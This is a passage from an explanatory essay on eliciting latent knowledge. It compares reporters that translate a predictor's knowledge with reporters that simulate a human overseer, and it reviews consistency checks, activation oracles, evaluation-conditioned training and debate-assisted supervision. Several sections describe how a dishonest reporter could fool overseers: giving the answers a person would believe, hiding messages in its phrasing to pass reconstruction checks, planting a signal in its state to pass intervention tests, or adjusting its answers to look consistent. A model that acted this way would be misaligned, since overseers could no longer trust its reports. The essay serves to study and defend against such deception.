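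But a predictor's way of representing the world need not change gradually. The predictor might track gliders as objects at first, then add a second method that tracks cells, and average the two forecasts. The second method needs a whole new translation from the start, even while it has little influence on the forecast. Simulating a person could then be easier than building that translation. The result might be a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

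### Reusing the predictor's model of people

So far, we have counted the full description of the overseer toward the simulator's length. But a predictor trained on footage of people already has to model how they behave, and a reporter trained together with it can hardly avoid reusing that model. *h* then shrinks to roughly the length of an instruction for finding the right part of the predictor.

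Christiano and colleagues treat this as a secondary problem when the overseer is unaided. Developers might find a way to stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model, but the reporter could then learn its own, which might still be shorter than a translator. They also doubt that the predictor's model of people could be used to favor the translator. The information about people in a translator could help shorten the description of the predictor, but so could the information in a simulator, and the two savings would roughly cancel.

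Reuse matters more for a helped overseer because it can also remove part of *a*. In the middle row of the table above, help made the translator smaller than the simulator, at 5 × 10⁹ parameters against 1.1 × 10¹⁰. If the predictor already contained everything about the person and 60% of what the assistants added, the simulator would need only 4 × 10⁹ parameters of its own and would again be smaller than the translator.

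How much of the help a predictor models depends on its training data. Training only on footage of a pedestal and a door will teach it little about how people use AI advice, while recordings of operators consulting their assistants, or the assistants' teaching material, may teach it a great deal. Developers therefore have a reason to keep those recordings and that material out of the training data, although a capable predictor might infer some of their content from what the operators do.

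### Which kinds of help are cheap to simulate

| Feature of the help | Effect on the simulator |
|---|---|
| The same lessons apply to every scene | Cheap: it stores them once |
| The overseer's verdicts follow a simple pattern | Cheap: it learns the pattern and skips the deliberation |
| The predictor already models people with AI assistants | Cheap: it reuses that model |
| The assistants make a new search for each question | Expensive, unless it can guess what they find |
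| The labels depend on hidden information, such as encrypted text | Expensive or impossible to match |
| The outcome of a debate is as hard to predict as the question is to answer | Expensive: it has no general shortcut |

An overseer's verdicts can be surprisingly easy to predict. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for all the predictor's computation that it relies on, as well as its own. Suppose the predictor works through events in order, and a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The simulator has to wait, because the screen might rip later and reveal the robbery. This seems to favour the translator, which relies on less of the predictor's computation.

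The advantage reverses if a more careful robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the overseer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but nobody can yet tell whether it will be stolen, so the simulator can answer first. AI assistants that searched for signs of rigging would make this early prediction harder, because the simulator would also have to establish that they would find none. But if they ran the same inspection every time, the simulator could learn which tricks pass.

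Debate is the kind of help that has a mathematical result about difficulty. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues treated the judge as a program that works in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI supplies an answer with supporting evidence, such a judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a much larger class. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. One example is working out who wins a board game on a board of any size, if the number of moves is limited.

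So a reporter that could quickly predict every such verdict could also quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. In the hardest cases, then, predicting the winner of a debate is no easier than answering the question.

The theorem gives limited protection. It concerns the hardest debates, but most debates about a vault might follow a pattern that a reporter can learn. It also assumes perfect debaters. Real assistants have limited computing power, so a simulator can always reproduce their debate by using as much computation as they did. And when debate settles the question correctly, a simulator that predicts the verdict gives the right answer anyway. The useful cases are debates that take a lot of computation to predict but concern facts that the predictor has already worked out for its own forecast.

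### Hard questions have to appear in training

Making an overseer's answers hard to simulate isn't enough to make training favor the translator. Suppose an operator encrypts a message and holds the encrypted text up to the camera. The operator can label the scene with perfect confidence, and no simulator could work out the message in a reasonable time. But a predictor that has seen only the encrypted text can't work it out either, so the translator has no knowledge of the message to report. Both reporters get the question wrong, so training doesn't favor either one.

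A useful question is one that the predictor must answer to forecast the video, but whose answer the video does not reveal. For example, a long chain of gears might carry the diamond into one of ten identical drawers and also set the colour of a lamp. The camera records the gears' starting positions and the lamp. To forecast the colour, the predictor traces the whole chain and so computes which drawer holds the diamond. The operator later opens the drawers off camera and labels the scene.

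If tracing the gears takes 10¹² operations, the translator can read off a result that the predictor has already computed. A simulator has to trace the gears again, make errors, or read the drawer from the predictor's state, which requires something like a translator. A penalty on computation now counts against retracing the gears, and the training labels count against making errors.

The advantage disappears if such scenes come up only after training. The simulator can then leave out the gears, and its first mistake will occur when the vault is in use. The advantage also disappears if the scenes are too alike. With only fifty arrangements of gears in the training data, a simulator could memorise the drawer for each, which may take less space than a translator. Christiano and colleagues' general requirement is that no other change to the simulator should save more time than translation does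 for the same increase in length.

They think this approach "offers much more hope" than the others they had tried, and they cannot rule out that a cleverly designed dataset could make it work, but they do not offer one. The gears are easy to vary, but a dataset for a real vault would need many kinds of question with the same property, and the developers would have to know that the predictor had solved them. Besides teaching, AI assistants could help by designing scenes that require a lot of computation from anyone who does not know what really happened.

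### Consistency checks across scenes

Another way to discourage simulation is to compare a reporter's answers across scenes. One entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest imagined a series of robberies in which a thief raises a false screen in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it rises between two frames and the video shows nothing unusual. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the translator gives almost the same answer for both, but the simulator switches from "gone" to "in the room".

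To penalise this switch, developers need a way to tell which scenes are nearly the same. The distance between the predictor's internal states is an obvious but potentially misleading measure. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses what the sentence says.

Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler check based on correlations, using an example in which a robber steals the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. A certain pattern of memory access often leads to tampering. When the pattern occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. The overseer can see the pattern but does not know what it does, and would give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each.

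The simulator uses the predictor to determine that the diamond looks safe in half of these scenes. It then explains each of those scenes as the overseer would, citing tampering and a real defence equally often. Over many scenes, it reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time, but almost never both together. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator's answers show no such shortfall. A person would have to compare the simulator's answers across many scenes to notice the shortfall, because nothing looks wrong in any single scene.

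If the developers choose the scenes at random, a dishonest reporter cannot know which of its other answers they will compare, so it needs one story that is consistent across exponentially many possible scenes. Christiano and colleagues compare this to questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. In complexity theory, a weak examiner who can question two powerful witnesses separately can check far more claims than one who questions a single witness, and more than a judge who listens to two opponents argue. Even with exponential time, the witnesses generally cannot work out a false story that survives every possible combination of questions. Telling the truth might then take a reporter less computation than any other way of staying consistent.

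They are not confident that this would work, because a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent. It would start from the simulator's answers, find events that those answers link too strongly or too weakly, and adjust the answers until the suspicious pattern disappeared. Most of this work involves only the overseer's model, so the computation it needs does not grow with the predictor. But finding out in which direction the overseer is wrong about the visible effects of something like the memory pattern seems to require running the full predictor on many scenes.

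The dishonest reporter could avoid this much computation by using an intermediate model. If the overseer's model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might be good enough to reveal many of the overseer's errors. Running it a thousand times would take computation on the order of 2,000*N*, while a translator that had to read even a thousandth of the predictor would need about 10⁹ × *N*. The dishonest reporter would therefore pass the checks with a tiny fraction of the translator's computation.

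This reply assumes that a suitable intermediate model exists. AI help makes that assumption harder to satisfy, because the intermediate model has to predict what the camera will show better than the overseer's model does. If the assistants have enlarged the overseer's model from *N* to 10⁸ × *N*, a single run of an intermediate model twice that size takes 2 × 10⁸ × *N*. Faking with a thousand runs would then take 200 times as much computation as the translator. But if the assistants have taught the overseer only a few extra rules, as in the Game of Life, the intermediate model stays small and the reply still holds.

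Christiano and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect that some false story could pass the checks. If none could, the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth, without any preference for simple explanations that have worked before. That seems unlikely, since people often rely on such preferences to choose between theories that fit the same evidence. The checks can even favor a dishonest reporter, because some of an overseer's expectations about which events go together are mistaken, and a reporter that adjusts its answers to fit them may look more consistent than one that translates correctly. Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and leave open whether some check would make translating take much less computation than cheating.

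## Help that comes from inside the predictor

Lessons taught in advance take little compute to simulate, but an explanation of the predictor's internal state changes from scene to scene, and that state also contains the knowledge the developers want.

In the example where gears carry the diamond into one of ten drawers, an assistant inspects the predictor and tells the overseer that, according to the predictor's state, the diamond is in drawer 7. The overseer labels the scene accordingly. Let *x* be the footage and the plan, *s* the predictor's state, and *e*(*s*) the assistant's explanation. The overseer's answer now depends on both *x* and *e*(*s*), so a reporter that simulates this overseer has to reproduce the explanation. One way is to read *s* as the assistant did, which means the reporter translates *s* as part of its simulation.

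The reporter can avoid this work if it can predict from the footage what the assistant will say. For example, if the assistant only confirmed what the footage showed, the reporter could ignore *s* and still match every label. Developers therefore need training scenes in which the explanation would surprise someone who had seen only the footage and the plan.

### A dishonest reporter with a translator inside

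A reporter that translates internally may still give false answers. For example, the overseer may disbelieve a true explanation, and the simulator will copy that mistake. The reporter may also take shortcuts to save time. Christiano and colleagues think that better versions of their penalties on computation might produce reporters like this, which can translate but also use other tricks. They think the chance of getting even that far is less than one half.

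They would still count it as progress, because they think the hardest part may be finding any training task where the best strategy involves translating, even if that strategy isn't completely honest. A pure human simulator contains no description of how the predictor represents a diamond, so developers couldn't recover one by taking the simulator apart. A mixed reporter does contain that description, though the developers still have to separate it from the rest.

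Suppose the diamond is in the room exactly when nodes 38 and 187 of the predictor have equal values. The reporter has learned this translating rule, but it also uses a shortcut. If someone has already rigged the camera, it answers "in the room" without comparing the nodes. If the developers knew about the shortcut, they could write it into the reporter by hand and train only the rest. By assumption, the translating rule is the one that works best with the shortcut, so training should find that rule. The developers could then delete the shortcut and keep the translating rule.

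The developers usually won't know the shortcuts in advance. For that case, Christiano and colleagues suggest imitative generalisation, which searches for information that helps a person do a task, instead of training a network to do it directly. The information is like a notebook that a person with AI assistants uses to answer the training questions, under the same penalties as the reporter. The search keeps whichever notebook leads to the best score. One page might hold the rule about nodes 38 and 187, and another might hold the shortcut. The developers then ask the same person to ignore the score and use the notebook to answer truthfully.

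This works only if the search finds useful tricks at least as well as ordinary gradient descent does. A person's background knowledge should help, but the notebook has to be usable by people, which may take more computation than building the same tricks into a network. The person also has to know what each page is about. A page with the instruction "compare nodes 38 and 187" might be about where the diamond is, or about what an onlooker will believe about it.

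### The explainer is also a reporter

An explainer can fail in the same way as a reporter because it does the same job. If people rate its explanations during training, they can check them against the footage and what they know about cameras, but not against what the predictor represents. An explainer that reports a working camera whenever the video looks normal will get good ratings. When a plan corrupts the camera's memory, this explainer will make the overseer more confident in a false label.

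It also removes the need for the reporter to translate the predictor's state. If the explanation is only what sounds right given the footage, a reporter can produce it from the footage alone.

Christiano and colleagues see the same difficulty in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In an easy case, a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, and researchers find it by looking through the neurons. That neuron might instead track whether a human will *think* the diamond is there, but researchers could tell which from its connections to other neurons. In a hard case, the concept is a complicated function of many parts of the network, and describing that function may take more information than describing the predictor. A search with so much freedom can "make up" the structure that people hope to find. For instance, a readout with 1,000 adjustable parameters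 can usually match 1,000 labels exactly, even if the network doesn't represent what the labels describe.

One way to avoid this circularity is to score explanations without asking people whether they approve. Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed rewarding a reporter if a second model could reconstruct the predictor's activations from its answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes a current technique with a similar structure, natural language autoencoders, in which one model puts activations into words and another turns the words back into activations.

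Good reconstruction shows that the words carry information about the activations, but not that they mean what people take them to mean. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. With ten yes-or-no questions about the far side of the moon, it could send any of 1,024 messages. Some entrants responded by limiting the wording and checking answers for consistency, which makes hiding information harder. However, the footage never settles every question, and it may not settle whether tampering occurred. A reporter could then use its answer about tampering as part of the code.

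Another proposal was to test explanations by intervening on the predictor's state. The developers make the smallest change that switches the reporter's answer from "in the room" to "gone", then rerun the rest of the predictor's computation and check whether the other answers change as they should. For example, the reporter should now say that the pedestal is empty. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by reserving some unimportant part of the state for a signal. The smallest change would then put the signal there, and the reporter would respond by simulating what a person would say about the altered scene.

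### Recognising a true match

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless hope that people would know a correct translation when they saw it. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program, a computer to run it on and the software that turns its state into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules through ordinary science, but we might need only a few years to find which parts of the running program correspond to people and furniture, because we could watch it step by step. Once we found the right correspondence, our understanding might "click into place".

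This is plausible because a few facts can be enough to identify a concept, which leaves many other facts for testing the match. Someone might describe diamond as rare, hard, sparkling and present in the Earth's mantle. If developers found a pattern in the predictor that fitted all four facts, they could check it against facts they had left out, such as that diamond burns in pure oxygen. A pattern that fitted the first four only by chance should soon fail these checks, but a human simulator would pass them because it is built from everything that people believe about diamonds.

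Christiano and colleagues' favourite idea for telling a translator from a simulator is to ask why the reporter passes. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A translator might meet this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each of the two times, with a strong connection between them, whereas a simulator meets it because it searches for stories that people would find consistent.

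One version of the idea tests the hypothesis *H* that the reporter correctly matches the parts of the two models that refer to the same things. The developers would estimate how likely they were to find a given reason for consistency if *H* were true, and how likely they were to find it in a random reporter. If the prior odds of *H* were one in a million, the first probability would have to be more than a million times the second before *H* became more likely than not. The simulator's search for consistent stories already explains its success, so that success would add little support for *H*.

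Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say what a "reason" is and have no general account of how people would recognise a correct match. They want a procedure that would work for any predictor's model of the world. They would accept one that is too slow to use, as long as a team of people with AI assistants could carry it out given enough time. Without such a procedure, they are again looking for a reporter that fits the labels, and may find a simulator.

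### Starting from a simple predictor

People might be able to verify an explanation of a very simple predictor and then work up to more complex ones. The contest proposal mentioned earlier would do this with a series of predictors *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, reporters *R*₁ to *R*ₙ and a penalty on the change from one reporter to the next. The Alignment Research Center discusses this separately from the idea of AIs that help people train better AIs, but the two can be combined, with *R*₁ explaining how *M*₁ interprets scenes while the overseer labels them for *R*₂.

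In the vault, *M*₁ might track only doors and people, so that anyone can check *R*₁'s answers. After that, extending the translator a little at each step should be easier than switching to a simulator. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common expectation among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it so.

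But *R*₁ can pass on only what *M*₁ knows, so the overseer is always one predictor behind. If *M*₂ is the first to understand a trick, *R*₁'s help won't reveal it and the label may be false. Then only the penalty on change protects honesty. Mistakes can also accumulate, since a bad reporter misleads the overseer who trains the next one. If each step independently had a 99% chance of preserving honesty, the chance of preserving it through 100 steps would be 37%.

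The series is most likely to break when a predictor acquires a new way of forecasting, which the Alignment Research Center calls a mode. In the Game of Life, this happened when a predictor that tracked gliders began to track individual cells as well. If translating the cell-based mode takes 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters and simulating the helped overseer takes 1.1 × 10¹⁰, the penalty favours simulation for that mode, even if the predictor as a whole has grown by only 1%. The previous reporter can't help, because it can find gliders only in the old mode.

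The predictor might already translate between its two modes of prediction. For example, it could simulate an important region cell by cell and the rest as gliders. It would then have to convert between the two, and the reporter could reuse that conversion. The Alignment Research Center replies that the worrying cases are those in which translation is more complicated than either mode. In those cases, the predictor would gain more accuracy by devoting the parameters that translation would need to the new mode, until that mode replaced the old one, and it might never learn to translate.

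### When a linear translation exists

The mathematical results are more encouraging if the predictor's concepts and the human's differ only by a linear map. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to learn what people value from ratings that contain mistakes. They treat each rating as a judgment of what the person *believed* had happened. In an early experiment by other researchers, people approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Their approval is still good evidence that they valued grasping.

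The theory uses four objects:

- *λ*(*ξ*) lists how strongly each feature that the person cares about is really present in a course of events *ξ*.
- *ε*(*o*) lists how strongly the person believes each feature is present after seeing an observation *o*.
- *R* lists how much the person values each feature.
- *V* is the set of value lists that the developers consider possible.

The true value of the events is *G*(*ξ*) = *λ*(*ξ*) · *R*, and the person's rating is *G*ₒ(*o*) = *ε*(*o*) · *R*. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

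Lang and Forré illustrate this with a person who rates computer code on a list of four features, which are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Two snippets are valid and contain a vulnerability, so the true list for both is (1, 0, 0, 1). The person notices the vulnerability in snippet A but not in snippet B, and so believes that B's list is (0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person rates A at −2 and B at 1. Then validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability −3, so the true value of B is −2. The developers can make this correction without anyone showing the person the mistake.

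They could not have done so if the person had missed every vulnerability. No rating would then depend on the value of vulnerabilities, and the developers might infer a positive one. In general, some doubt remains if the value list could change by an amount *r*, within what *V* allows, without changing any rating, so that *ε*(*o*) · *r* = 0 for every observation. The ambiguity is the set of all resulting changes in true value, *λ*(*ξ*) · *r*. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears if every true list is a weighted sum of lists that the person believed on some occasion:

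*λ*(*ξ*) = Σ *Z*(*ξ*, *o*) × *ε*(*o*), summed over the observations *o*.

The weights *Z* may be any numbers, including negative ones. Applied to the ratings, the same weights give the true value of *ξ*.

This requires much less of the overseer than labelling every scene correctly. Plan 101 in the earlier example removed the diamond through a physical effect that the assistants never discovered, and the overseer believed the diamond was still there. But the overseer had recognised other thefts and given them low ratings, which is enough to show that a missing diamond is bad. The developers lack *λ*(*ξ*) for plan 101, the fact that the diamond is gone.

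Lang and Forré suggest getting such facts from a capable AI model. Let *λ̂*(*ξ*) be its internal activations when it reads the full course of events, and let *ε̂*(*o*) be the activations of a version that understands the observations only as well as the person does. Developers can use these in place of *λ* and *ε* if two conditions hold. The new lists must leave no ambiguity, and there must be a single linear map Ψ with

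Ψ*λ̂*(*ξ*) = *λ*(*ξ*) and Ψ*ε̂*(*o*) = *ε*(*o*).

Ψ only has to exist; nobody has to find it or explain it to the person. The developers fit a linear readout on *ε̂* that reproduces the ratings, then attach the same readout to *λ̂*. In effect, a human simulator accounts for the person's mistakes during training, and the developers replace it with the more capable model afterwards.

The simulator has to share the person's blind spots. Suppose *ε̂* detects the vulnerability in snippet B that the person missed. A and B then have identical lists but ratings of −2 and 1, and a least-squares fit gives both a value of −0.5, so vulnerable code looks much less harmful than it is. To reproduce the blind spots, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that a prompt may change what a model outputs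 without changing what it represents. For example, the middle layers of the models trained to make errors for "Bob" still mostly tracked the truth.

The guarantee also assumes that values add up linearly across features, that developers can observe the ratings directly and that the linear map is exact. To support the last assumption, Lang and Forré cite sparse autoencoders, which construct linear maps from a model's activations to features that people can interpret. They call their practical proposal preliminary and report no experiments on it. A linear map would miss Christiano and colleagues' hard cases, in which a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's state.

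### Tools that put activations into words

Activation oracles, which answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, are the closest existing equivalent to the assistant in this section. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra trained parameters. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Training the oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on a single high-end chip, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train such a model from scratch. They trained each oracle on the original model's activations, then used it on modified versions of that model without further training.

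*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the training data as pairs of an activation and a written answer about it. Somebody or something has to supply the answer, which is easy if the question is about text that the model has just read. But if the predictor knows a fact that people do not, nobody can write the answer, and the developers have to hope that honest answers about known facts carry over to unknown ones.

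An oracle's answers can also be biased. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. The researchers ask with the options in both orders and average the results, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last. An overseer would also want to know when an oracle is guessing, but its answers don't show how certain it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* quotes the makers of one oracle, who warn that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". Asking for a confidence estimate may not help, since earlier work found that a language model's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct.

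To measure accuracy, researchers plant facts that they can verify. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to use a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They trained oracles on different copies and asked each oracle for the word. The results below are for the copies that readily gave hints and were trained only on this game.

| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
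|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the model it had to read did worst, though it might have been expected to do best. The differences between oracles were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read. The experiment covered only five words and one base model, and a planted word is much simpler than a predictor's knowledge of cameras.

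Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the secret word inside an oracle that failed to name it, and they traced the failure to the later layers, where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. A possible reason is that the word was present throughout training, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. Training an explainer on the vault's own predictor could have the same effect if some form of tampering were present in every training scene. Bersia and Gaintseva found the word because they knew which word to look for, but the vault's overseer would have only the oracle's answer.

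## Training on several levels of help and testing on a higher one

Even if developers cannot tell whether an explanation of the predictor's state is faithful, they can compare overseers who have had different amounts of help. These comparisons can expose a reporter that only predicts what an onlooker would say, but they are harder to use against a reporter that predicts what the best available overseer would say.

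### A simple and a complex labelling process

In 2021 Christiano proposed labelling data in two ways. In the simple process, a person at the scene answers questions about it. In the complex process, people first collect much more evidence, such as camera footage, other people's answers and traces from computer programs, and may consult AI systems before deciding. The proposal has four steps:

1. The developers collect a small dataset of scenes that the simple process labels correctly.
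2. They use the complex process to find scenes that the simple process gets wrong. About a tenth as many as in the small dataset would do, and a generative model can invent some of them.
3. They add these scenes, with the corrected answers, to make a large dataset.
4. They train the reporter to match the large dataset.

The added scenes rule out a simulator of the simple process. But as in the example with 100 plans, the direct translator still ties with a simulator of the helped overseer.

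Holding back the added scenes as a test does not distinguish a translator from a simulator of the helped overseer, because both would pass. Developers could train on the easy scenes, test on the added ones, and start again from scratch whenever a reporter failed. But if one training run in 20 produced a translator and another one in 20 produced a simulator (invented figures), half of the reporters that passed would be simulators.

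Christiano knew that a model might learn whatever process produced its labels, and tried to give the translator an advantage in description length. His model would have two outputs. The main output must match the large dataset, and the second must agree with the main one on the small dataset. Such a model can be thought of as built in two stages. The first stage describes both outputs and part of the world, but leaves out how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, keeping only versions in which the two outputs agree. Most conceivable people would not use words the way a translator does, so requiring agreement rules out most of the possibilities, and the model has to store much less information about people.

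In Christiano's illustration, the translator takes 10,000 bits to specify, the simulator of the simple process takes 1,000 and the simulator of the complex process takes 2,000. Each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. If people use language correctly in only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of them, requiring agreement with a translator saves 10,000 bits.

| Main output | Other output | Length in bits | Saved by requiring agreement | Net length |
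|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simulator of the simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Translator | Simulator of the complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Simulator of the complex process | The same | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Simulator of the complex process | Simulator of the simple process | At least 2,000 | Less than 1,000, by assumption | More than 1,000 |

The table leaves out models whose main output simulates the simple process, because they get the added scenes wrong. The shortest remaining model has a translator as its main output. It is 1,000 bits shorter than the model that simulates the complex process twice, and this difference is the extra length Christiano assumed for simulating the complex process instead of the simple one.

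That assumption depends on AI help. A model cannot easily contain a simulation of assistants as large as itself, so it needs a cleverer way to predict their conclusions. But Christiano worried that a simulator of the simple process might need equally clever methods to run fast enough, which would remove the difference. The difference would also shrink if the simulator could store the assistants' lessons or reuse the predictor's model of people with assistants. And the savings might be smaller than in the example. If agreement on the small dataset determined only 8,000 of the translator's 10,000 bits, the first model in the table would need 3,000 bits, more than the one that simulates the complex process twice.

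*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which Evan Hubinger wrote after working with Christiano on the proposal, describes further problems with these savings. A dishonest model can save length by using a different requirement. If one part of each video is predictable from another, the model can require its description of the world to make that prediction correctly, and so avoid storing much of that description. An honest model can add the same requirement. But the requirement may already settle most of what agreement between the outputs would have settled about language, in which case the translator adds more length than it saves.

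Hubinger tried to repair this by requiring agreement on every possible input, not just the training data. No person could understand some of these inputs, so the rule has to exempt questions that are beyond the person in the model. A description of people with "rocks for brains", who understand nothing, then meets the requirement automatically. Because the requirement is now easy to meet, it saves too few bits to offset those needed to specify the translator. Hubinger calls this problem "basically fatal" to the repaired version. The criticism concerns the attempt to make translation take as few bits as simulation, and doesn't address the use of two labelling processes. But if translation takes more bits than simulation, those processes only rule out simulators of the simpler one.

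### A sequence of better overseers

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed using many levels instead of two. The overseers *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on each have more time for careful judgement or scientific inquiry than the one before, and their answers eventually become correct. The developers train the reporter on the answers of *H*(1) to *H*(*N*), hoping it will generalise to the truth, or at least to the answers of *H*(*K*) for some very large *K*.

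In the vault, *H*(1) might be an onlooker, *H*(2) an operator who knows the ordinary software tricks, and *H*(3) an AI-assisted overseer who also understands memory corruption. Suppose *H*(4) would discover the physical effect behind plan 101 and *H*(5) the trick behind plan 102, but the developers have the resources for only the first three. *H*(1), *H*(2) and *H*(3) each label only scenes they can judge correctly.

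The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter may learn to simulate *H*(*M*) for some *M* greater than *N*. A simulator of *H*(4) would match every label from the first three overseers and answer correctly about plan 101, but wrongly about plan 102. If simulating *H*(4) is simpler and faster than translating, nothing in training favours the translator. Testing on a higher level might not reveal the problem. If developers had held back plan 101 as a test, they would see the reporter do better than any overseer who had trained it, and might conclude that it was telling the truth.

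To prevent this, developers could keep the overseers' mistakes in the data and mark each label with the overseer's level of help. The reporter would have to repeat *H*(1)'s mistakes at level 1 and avoid them at level 3. A reporter that always answered like *H*(4), or always told the truth, would score worse in training. After training, the developers would ask the reporter for the answer at level 50.

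But the simplest way for a reporter to do well at every training level may be to model how the labels were produced, given the level. No overseer at level 50 ever labelled anything, so the most likely explanation for a level of 50 may be a typing error or some other accident. The Alignment Research Center expects such a reporter to behave badly at levels that the labelling process could never have produced. The reporter might repeat the answers of *H*(3), or try to predict what the person who mistyped the number would have said.

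The reporter could instead translate the predictor's state and then add the mistakes typical of each level. The developers would want this, because asking for a very high level might then produce a translation with no added mistakes. But training would favour this method only if it were simpler than modelling the overseers directly, so the earlier comparison between the lengths of translators and simulators still matters when levels are attached.

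### Evaluation-Conditioned Training

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a version of this idea on language models, using descriptions of evaluators instead of numbered levels. Each training prompt begins with a "monitor label" describing who will judge the answer. After training, the researchers use a label describing a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the model's answers will meet that evaluator's standard.

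In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on politically biased answers to 6,300 prompts. A label on each example described the evaluator as strongly or moderately progressive, or strongly or moderately conservative. Requests for arguments that matched the evaluator's politics had strong answers, and requests for opposing arguments had weak ones. The researchers then tested the model on 1,350 new pairs of opposing requests with a label it had not seen in training, "UNBIASED". Another AI model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally good.

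The other experiment was about agreeing with users. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, was given a sum of two one-digit numbers and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The label showed the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, and this determined a score *s*. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for pointing this out and *s* for agreeing. When the user was right, it earned 0 for disagreeing and at least 1 for agreeing. In training, *s* varied from 0.5 to 1.5, which the label showed as 33% to 100%. In the main test, the label showed 0%.

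Each experiment included one model given no labels and one given randomly shuffled labels, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference.

| Result | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Model before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed pairs of political answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Political requests refused | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| False-positive rate for wrong sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
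| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments. In the political one, the model was most even-handed before any of this training. Training on biased data made it less even-handed, but correct labels prevented a little under half of that decline. The researchers are cautious about the size of this effect because the model that graded the answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training data.

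The average for the sums combines training runs with very different results. Six of nine runs with correct labels learned to follow them, while the other three kept agreeing with users. The researchers also chose which stage of each run to keep by testing the model at a suggestibility of about 17%, which was outside the training range. A vault owner could not choose this way, because doing so requires knowing the right answers at a level of oversight that nobody has reached.

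The step from training to testing was also smaller than it looks. Agreeing with a wrong sum earned more reward than correcting it only when *s* was above 1, so the truthful answer already earned more on about half of the training prompts. The model could learn to be truthful when the percentage was low and extend this to even lower percentages. In the vault, by contrast, no overseer in training would have rewarded the right answer about plan 101.

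Neither experiment can distinguish a truthful model from one that simulates a better evaluator. For the sums, an evaluator with no suggestibility rewards exactly the true answers, so the two models would reply identically. The political experiment has no true answers to compare with, since its aim is to satisfy an unbiased evaluator. Questions that even careful experts get wrong in predictable ways would be more informative, because if the label described a careful expert, a model that simulated one would make the same mistakes.

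The researchers consider an objection similar to the Alignment Research Center's, that a model may use a label only to identify a real evaluator, and ignore a label for an evaluator who could not exist. They reply that a model will probably take the label's description at face value to some extent, because it reduces the model's uncertainty about the evaluation, but they remain unsure. They also describe the method as drawing on a model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator, so even complete success might produce a very good simulator of that evaluator.

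### What students learn from helped supervisors

Another way to study the problem is to give a weak supervisor AI help, train a stronger student on the resulting labels, and see which mistakes the student makes. Burns and colleagues introduced the basic design, without the help, in 2023 and found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels consistently outperformed their supervisors. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) added debate. Two auxiliary models argued for and against each answer to a science question, and the weak model read their final explanations before labelling the answer.

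In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter model as both debater and student. They trained four weak 7-billion-parameter models on correct answers, with transcripts of the debates as additional input. They then averaged the four models' predictions on other questions and used the averages as the student's labels.

| Task | Unaided weak model | Its student | Student of debate-helped models | Student trained on correct answers |
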